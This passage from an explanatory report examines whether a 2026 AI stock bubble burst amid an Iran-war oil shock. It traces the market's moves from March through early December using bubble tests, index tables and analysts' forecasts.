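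To address this, they estimated how much of the level of share prices technology justified, then tested the rest for a bubble. For the AI rally, they measured how the Nasdaq had moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019. They used that relationship to predict the index from 2020 to 2025, and looked for explosive growth in the gap between the actual and predicted levels. They found none, and the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the prediction. When they applied the same method to the dot-com boom, the gap grew explosively between December 1999 and March 2000, although that result weakened or disappeared when they changed the years used for the estimate.

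This evidence against a bubble is weaker than it looks, because the most important of the three measures is questionable. In the 2006–2019 data, each extra 1% of investment in information technology went with a Nasdaq about 2.1% higher. The method therefore treats the boom in data-centre spending as a reason for high share prices, although investors' main worry was that the spending would not pay off. High share prices may also have encouraged the spending. If a bubble raised prices by 20% and led companies to invest 7% more, the method would count about 15 of those 20 percentage points as justified. With the relationship found for 1975–1990, it would count only about 3.

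Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that a positive result from their test is trustworthy because this kind of feedback can only hide a bubble, so a negative result does not rule one out.

The adjustment also mattered less for the index than the simulations might suggest, because even the standard test, which makes no allowance for technology, found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025. An earlier study by Basele, Phillips and Shi had found one with the same kind of test, and the BIS found one in the S&P 500. These results vary with the index, the dates and the treatment of inflation, so they are weak evidence for or against a bubble.

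Among individual companies, the standard test classed the shares of Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia as explosive. After the researchers adjusted for each company's revenue and research spending, the test classed only Tesla and Apple that way. Alphabet's rise can therefore be explosive, as Sarkar and Wells found, and still have a basis in its business.

### Bubbles in parts of the AI industry

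Every method of detecting a bubble can miss something, so Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, proposed combining several. They would first measure how much each company depends on AI, then examine its expected cash flows, its share price over time, the hype around it and whether its investment can pay for itself. They would do this separately for each layer of the industry, from chips and data centres to AI developers and the companies that build on their models.

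Their payback test requires yearly AI revenue to cover the equipment's loss of value, its running costs and a return on the money invested. Assuming a 10% return and a five-year life, as before, the hyperscalers' $650 billion must bring in about $171 billion a year after running costs. If the equipment lasts only three years, it must bring in about $261 billion a year. Nobody yet knows which lifespan is closer, so an estimate of what AI shares are worth has to cover both.

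Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the most danger in privately held AI developers, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. The big listed suppliers had more support from sales, including Nvidia's $81.6 billion of revenue in one quarter. Wang and Chen based this judgement on existing research, and their paper proposes a combined test but does not run it.

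If the bubbles were in private AI developers, the March selloff is poor evidence that one was bursting, because those companies are not in the Nasdaq and their valuations change mainly when they raise money. Developers in trouble could still hurt listed companies by cancelling orders, and reports about OpenAI's data-centre plans briefly raised that prospect in late March.

### Fragile without a bubble

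None of these tests examined the selloff itself. Chen and colleagues' data end in December 2025, the month the BIS published its warning. Sarkar and Wells also used prices from 2026, but their rule requires a month of low readings before an episode counts as over, so it could not have confirmed in mid-March that a bubble had burst that month. None of the tests could have supported Hulbert's headline when it appeared.

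A market can also be prone to a sharp fall without being in a bubble. Wang and Chen cite research by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You on industries whose shares had soared. These industries were more likely than others to crash, but their average returns afterwards were not unusually low. If the shares had generally been overpriced, those returns should have been unusually low. The thin cash holdings, concentrated index and record-low correlations of February 2026 therefore support Hulbert's claim of fragility much better than his claim of a bubble.

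## What the April recovery and later falls show

On 15 April 2026 the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,022.95, 10.7% above its March low and 2.1% above its last close before the first strikes of the war. The Nasdaq rose eleven days in a row and passed its October record, according to Towfighi in *S&P and Nasdaq hit record highs, continuing remarkable recovery from war shock*.

AI companies led the rebound. A fund that tracks the Magnificent Seven gained nearly 18% between 30 March and 15 April, while a fund of the other S&P 500 companies gained about 8%, according to NBC News Clone's *S&P 500 hits new all-time high as investors shrug off Iran war*. The seven therefore supplied about half of the S&P 500's rise, although they made up about a third of its value. Nvidia's shares rose eleven days in a row, the company's longest winning streak, from about $165 to nearly $200 (Evans, 2026, *Nvidia breaks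 records as Wall Street makes ‘astonishing’ recovery*).

### Why the rebound counts against a bursting bubble

Nvidia and the other giants recovered fastest, within days of the ceasefire in the Persian Gulf. If a bubble had burst, the shares that rose most on hope should have fallen furthest and stayed down, since a ceasefire would not have given investors a new reason to believe in AI profits.

The Nasdaq also regained what it had lost between October and February, before the war, so its October peak was not a lasting top. Hulbert was right that technology shares had been falling before the first strike, but that decline ended in the spring, while the conflict was still unresolved.

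Some of the winter's losses lasted. Microsoft gained 10% in three days but was more than 13% down for the year. Shares in the software company ServiceNow, in Oracle and in the private credit manager Ares all rose strongly on 15 April, yet Choe reported that they remained between 12% and 39% lower for the year. Investors had sold these shares because of worries about software, AI debt and private credit, and those worries had not gone away.

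### Three replies

One reply is that oil was still expensive. Brent settled at $94.93 on 15 April, 31% above its last price before the war, and the ten-year bond yield had reversed only about a third of its wartime rise. If oil and interest rates caused the March fall, it seems odd that shares recovered fully while both were still elevated. This counts against the war explanation more than it supports the bubble claim.

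Investors expected the shortage to end soon, which partly explains the recovery. Evans reported that traders on Polymarket, a betting site, saw a 59% chance of a permanent peace deal by the end of May and 72% by the end of June. But shares rose above their old price. The end of a scare should only return them to that price, less any lasting damage, so something else must have improved.

Relief about the war probably started the April rebound, and higher expected profits most likely helped carry shares past their old record. Analysts had kept raising their profit forecasts throughout the fighting, and the bank UBS found "scant evidence" of damage from the war in those revisions. Bank of America and Morgan Stanley then beat forecasts on 15 April. That week the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML raised their revenue forecasts, and ASML said customers were speeding up their expansion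 plans. These results came too late to start the rally, since the S&P 500 had already gained 9.8% by 14 April.

Single-day moves suggest the same mixture. On the four days in March when war news moved the S&P 500 by more than 1%, the Nasdaq moved 1.2 to 1.3 times as far. The ratio was similar on 17 April, when Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz open to commercial ships. Brent fell 9.1%, the S&P 500 rose 1.2% and the Nasdaq rose 1.5% (Choe, 2026, *Oil is back to early war days*). United Airlines and the cruise company Royal Caribbean, which both burn a lot of fuel, gained more than 7%. On 15 April, by contrast, the Nasdaq rose twice as far as the S&P 500 and the Dow fell slightly, which looks more like enthusiasm for AI.

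The remaining argument for a bubble is that one can rebound before it ends. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a selloff that fails to burst a bubble strengthens it. There were signs of speculation in April. Shares in Allbirds, a shoe company, rose 582% in a day after it announced a move into AI computing and a new name, NewBird AI. But anyone who makes this argument has to give up the claim, made in Hulbert's headline, that the bubble burst in March.

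### The record of 6 October

The autumn was a harder test of the replies about oil and profits. The S&P 500 reached 7,818.93 on 6 October, when Brent was above $100 and the ten-year yield was far higher than in March.

| Date | What it marks | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Brent, $ a barrel | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Last close before the war | 6,878.88 | 22,668.21 | 72.48 | 3.97% |
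| 27 March | Fifth losing week ends | 6,368.85 | 20,948.36 | 112.57 | 4.43% |
| 15 April | First record after the ceasefire | 7,022.95 | 24,016.02 | 94.93 | 4.28% |
| 24 July | Renewed fighting | 7,411.98 | 24,975.82 | 96.78 | 4.68% |
| 6 October | S&P 500 record | 7,818.93 | 27,599.79 | 100.58 | 5.28% |
| 20 November | S&P 500 correction | 6,910.39 | 22,617.73 | 92.57 | 4.93% |
| 4 December | Renewed fall in AI shares | 7,297.07 | 24,186.78 | 91.63 | 5.02% |

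Choe (2026) pointed out in *US stocks rise to a new record* that many of the fears behind the March fall had come true by October. The war had kept oil expensive, inflation was worse and borrowing cost more. But analysts expected S&P 500 companies' third-quarter earnings per share to be nearly 30% higher than a year earlier, after two quarters of growth above 25%. The index had risen only about 13% since late October 2025, so investors were paying less for each dollar of profit.

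Expensive oil and high interest rates can therefore limit share prices without preventing a recovery. If so, the level of oil prices alone cannot explain the March selloff. Investors must also have feared something that did not happen, such as a recession or a collapse in profits.

The October record also depended heavily on AI. Nvidia was up 28.3% for the year, about twice the broad market's gain, while the Dow was still about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

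### Two falls in June

Technology shares fell sharply twice in June, and both falls began with news about chips. The first came after the chip designer Broadcom gave a disappointing forecast for its AI business late on Wednesday 3 June. Shares fell the next day and again on Friday, when a report showed that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, nearly twice the number forecast. Investors concluded that the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise interest rates (Ma (2026), in *Markets face triple threat of Iran war reigniting, AI bubble popping*).

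The United States and Iran had been exchanging fire around the strait, and that Sunday Iran launched missiles at Israel for the first time since the ceasefire. Brent rose 2.8%, while S&P 500 futures, which let investors trade the index outside market hours, fell 0.19%. This was only a first reaction, but it was tiny compared with the moves in March.

SpaceX was about to sell at least $75 billion of shares, and some investors also worried that buyers might have to sell other shares to pay for them. The sale can't have caused much of the fall on 4 and 5 June, which followed Broadcom's forecast and the jobs report. SpaceX's shares gained nearly 50% in their first three days of trading but were below the sale price a month later.

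The June fall makes it easier to separate the two causes because the war news was good, with the United States and Iran apparently ending hostilities and oil prices and bond yields falling. Then the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix said it planned to slow its AI memory business. South Korea's Kospi index had its fifth-worst day on Tuesday 23 June, and by Friday it was 10% below the previous week's record (Ma, 2026, *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*).

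In the United States, the Nasdaq lost at least 2.6% that Tuesday and was heading for its worst week in more than a year. Strong results from Micron on Wednesday did not end the selling. Other bad news followed, including a report that OpenAI might delay its own share sale until 2027.

Even so, the S&P 500 was then at about 7,370, roughly 16% above its March low, and by 13 August it had set another record. Reuters' *Iran war and AI boom drive wild ride on global markets* (2026) reported that the Kospi finished the first half of the year up about 100% despite the fall. Over the same six months, the Magnificent Seven lost value as a group. Chip makers now led AI shares, in place of the giants that had led the April rebound.

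AI news could therefore cause a sharp fall without oil contributing. One such fall also reveals little about a bubble, since the boom continued for at least three months after 23 June.

### July: another oil shock, a smaller fall

July came closest to a repeat of March. Brent rose back above $100 on 23 July after a sharp escalation in the war. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Stocks waver on Wall Street while crude oil prices fall*, Theodore Bunzel of Lazard Asset Management warned that the energy market had "far less resilience than in the spring" because the world had used up many of its reserves. The United States was also imposing new tariffs on nearly all imports.

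Shares fell less than they should have if expensive oil had the same effect every time. The S&P 500 had its first two losing weeks in a row since March, but it ended the second at 7,411.98, slightly above its level in late June. On that Friday, Micron fell 7% and Broadcom 2.7%, although more of the index's companies rose than fell. The index had at least one worse day in late July, when it lost 1.2% or more, but it was at a record within three weeks.

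A second closure of the strait may have frightened investors less because profits had not collapsed during the first one in the spring. A shock also moves prices less if investors already think it possible.

Events in July pose a problem for the view that high valuations worsened the war's damage in March. By the CAPE, the market was at least as expensive in June as it had been before the war. If high valuations made March so bad, a new oil shock should have hurt again. Supporters of that view could reasonably reply that profits were growing faster by then, or that the surprise was smaller, but either reply makes valuations a less important part of the explanation.

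Oil prices still mattered to shares in September. In the second week of the month, shares fell as oil rose, then regained much of the loss when oil eased, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026).

### From 22 October to the November correction

On 22 October, the S&P 500 fell 1.21% and the Nasdaq fell 2.60% in its worst day since 23 June, while the Dow rose 0.02%, according to International Business Times' *AI Spending Woes and Rising Oil Prices Weighed on Markets* (2026). Reporters blamed both rising oil prices and worries about AI spending, but the flat Dow points mainly to AI, because expensive oil should also have hurt the retailers, manufacturers and banks in that index.

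Hedge funds' bets against shares had been close to a five-year high. If prices had risen, the funds might have had to buy shares quickly to limit their losses, pushing prices up further. No such rebound took the S&P 500 back to its record. Shares tied to data centres slumped again on 5 November (Associated Press, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026).

The worst day was 20 November, when the S&P 500 lost 3.7%, leaving it 11.6% below its October record, and the Nasdaq lost 5.3%. Nvidia fell 13.8%, AMD 13.3% and Micron 13.9%, according to Troise and Veiga's *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 was briefly more than 20% below its high (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026). Anthropic's shares fell 9.1%, a day after the company sold them to the public in the largest such offering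 ever.

ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) listed several causes:

- Investors doubted that AI profits would justify share prices and the heavy borrowing for data centres.
- The Federal Reserve was about to raise interest rates, which would make that borrowing more expensive.
- Democrats had won the midterm elections, and many of them promised to regulate AI or stop new data centres.
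- Jensen Huang had lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over advanced chips that ended up in China.

Karan Ramchandani of the investment firm Post Oak Group said Huang's departure "may have been the catalyst" but that worries about technology had been building for some time. Hulbert had made the same argument in March about a different trigger, but it was more convincing in November because the trigger, the worries and the losses all concerned AI companies.

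### How the autumn falls differed from March

Between 6 October and 20 November, Brent fell 8% and the ten-year yield fell by 0.35 percentage points. Both changes should have helped shares, yet the S&P 500 had its first correction since 2025. Even without a new oil shock, doubts about AI were enough to cause a larger fall than the one in March.

In March, bonds fell with shares, as they usually do when investors fear inflation. But on 20 November, investors bought bonds, pushing the ten-year yield down from 5.04% to 4.93%. Most shares outside technology rose that day.

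Dividing the Nasdaq's loss by the S&P 500's gives a rough comparison of the falls. The ratio should be higher when problems in the technology sector cause the fall.

| Period | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq loss for each 1% off the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 13 March | −3.6% | −2.5% | 0.7% |
| 13 to 27 March | −4.0% | −5.2% | 1.3% |
| 22 October | −1.2% | −2.6% | 2.1% |
| 6 October to 20 November | −11.6% | −18.1% | 1.6% |
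| 4 December | −1.5% | −2.4% | 1.6% |

The first two weeks of the war were nothing like the autumn episodes. Late March was closer, but its ratio of 1.3 was typical for the Nasdaq on days of big war news. This weakens the case that a loss of faith in AI drove the late March selling, though the measure is too crude to rule out that AI concerns, such as the news about memory chips, played a smaller part. The comparison also covers only a few episodes, and reporters had already blamed AI for the autumn ones.

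The war also contributed to November's fall. It had kept oil expensive, which added to inflation, and the Federal Reserve was planning to raise rates because of that inflation. The war may therefore have harmed AI shares more by gradually raising the cost of debt than it did in its first month.

### How Owen Lamont changed his mind

Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian, uses four signs to identify a bubble: overvaluation, "bubble beliefs", heavy sales of new shares and an inflow of money from investors. In February he saw every sign except the share sales. Companies were buying back roughly $1 trillion of their own stock and few were going public, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*. In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont took the absence of heavy share sales as evidence that there was no bubble, "at least not yet".

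Share sales matter because managers know their companies well and gain by selling shares that are too expensive. Suppose a company has 100 shares that its managers think are worth $50 each, but the market price is $80. If the company sells 25 new shares at that price, it raises $2,000. The company is then worth $7,000 by the managers' estimate, or $56 a share. The old shareholders gain $6 a share and the new ones lose $24.

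That missing sign appeared after the March selloff. In June, SpaceX raised $85.7 billion and Alphabet raised almost as much. SK Hynix then made the largest sale of foreign shares in US history, and Anthropic made a record offering in November.

Lamont's warnings grew stronger over the same months. In June he pointed to the very wide spread of returns across stocks. Over the summer he noted that SK Hynix's new American shares cost 49% more than its Korean ones (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist says it’s ‘panic season’ in markets*). This gap is unusually direct evidence of a wrong price. Both kinds of share are claims on the same company, so no forecast of AI profits can justify the difference, though obstacles to exchanging one for the other might help it last.

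He also said, much as Deluard had in February, that the index was calm while individual shares moved sharply. Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value on 30 July, and Apple lost $360 billion the next day. Yet in the two weeks after its 13 August record, the S&P 500 never moved more than 1% in a day. This time the calm lasted into October, which confirms that low correlation between shares is a poor predictor of when they will fall.

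*'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by 18 November Lamont saw all four signs and put the chance of a bubble at 70%. He reached that figure by judgement, not calculation. But by his account the case for a bubble was much weaker in March than in November, which suggests that Hulbert was early.

AI companies may also have sold shares to pay for data centres, which require enormous sums. Alphabet was spending more cash than its business produced. A company that needs money may sell shares even when they are fairly priced, so share sales were a less reliable sign of a bubble in 2026 than they would be in an industry with little to build.

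### The BIS's warning on data-centre investment

In its annual report at the end of June, the BIS went further than in its earlier warnings and compared the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. All three earlier booms began with a useful technology and, the BIS observed, ended in recessions when investment reversed (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

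The five largest hyperscalers were on course to spend more than $1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined. The BIS economists were most concerned about competition. Each company expects only a few winners, so none wants to fall behind, and together they may spend more than AI can earn back. The economists modeled this with contest theory, in which rivals must spend money for a chance at a prize.

In a standard contest, n equal companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Total spending is then:

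V(n − 1)/n

In an invented example with a prize of $1,000 billion, two companies would spend $500 billion between them and five would spend $800 billion, so more rivals leave less profit for the industry. If the prize turns out to be worth only $700 billion, the five together lose $100 billion. An industry can therefore invest too much even when each company acts sensibly. The real contest may be less wasteful, because several AI companies can succeed at once and data centres have other uses.

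The BIS also worried that losses would spread through circular financing between AI companies and through data-centre leases that let the tenant leave early. If the hyperscalers cut their spending, chip makers, builders, AI developers and private lenders would all lose income at about the same time.

The report linked this danger to the war. Investors were assuming that the oil shortage would be temporary and that the AI boom would continue. If inflation lasted, central banks would have to raise rates, which could end the boom by making its debts too expensive. This differs from the view that the war hit an overpriced market in March, because it places the war's effect months later. By autumn, parts of the warning had come true, including higher rates and a fall in AI shares, but investment had not collapsed.

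The BIS warned about what companies were spending but did not call the boom a bubble. A company can waste money on data centres even if its share price is reasonable.

### Forecasts against results

Other forecasters also revised their forecasts, usually in the direction prices had just moved. In March, JPMorgan's strategists cut their year-end target for the S&P 500 to 7,200. In June they raised it from 7,600 to 7,800, though they warned of a possible "flash crash" in popular shares.

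Capital Economics predicted in June that the index would rise to 8,250 by the end of 2026 and then fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027. On 4 December the index would have needed to rise 13% in less than four weeks to reach 8,250. The firm was right that chip shares would become the market's weak point, but the large fall came earlier than it expected.

Hulbert's autumn columns were more accurate than his March one. He had written that a top could not be ruled out, and the record set on 6 October still stood in early December. He had also reported Hayes Martin's forecast of a 10 to 15% fall, which came true within six weeks.

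### The market in early December

Shares recovered quickly after 20 November. The S&P 500 gained 5.6% the following week, its best week in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). The index closed at 7,298.34 on 27 November but was still heading for its worst November since 2008 (Reuters, 2026, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*).

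A week later the index was at almost the same level. On 4 December it lost 1.5%, although more of its companies rose than fell. Nvidia fell 7.8%, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive, but senators had questioned him the day before about the chips that reached China.

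That close left the S&P 500 6.7% below its October record and 6.1% above its last close before the war. The Nasdaq was 12% below its 6 October close and 6.7% above its pre-war level. Even on 20 November, both indexes closed almost 9% above their March lows, so investors who sold at those lows because they feared a bubble had burst had still not been proved right.

The war continued in November, with Saudi Arabia bombing Houthi-held parts of Yemen and the Houthis firing missiles back. Brent cost $91.63 on 4 December, 26% more than before the war, but had fallen that week as American supplies increased. It had ranged between roughly $72 and $114 since February, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, even though employers had cut 6,000 jobs in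 November.

David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs said in November that a bubble was bursting and had "much further to go". Dan Ives, who had called Microsoft's January fall a chance to buy, disagreed and thought investors were panicking.

The later debate had better evidence to draw on than in March, when worries about AI spending rested mostly on forecasts. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the fourth quarter. Two flat months may reflect a poorly received model rather than weak demand for AI. But OpenAI had promised to buy a large part of the computing power that other companies were borrowing to build, so slower growth at OpenAI threatens their income too.
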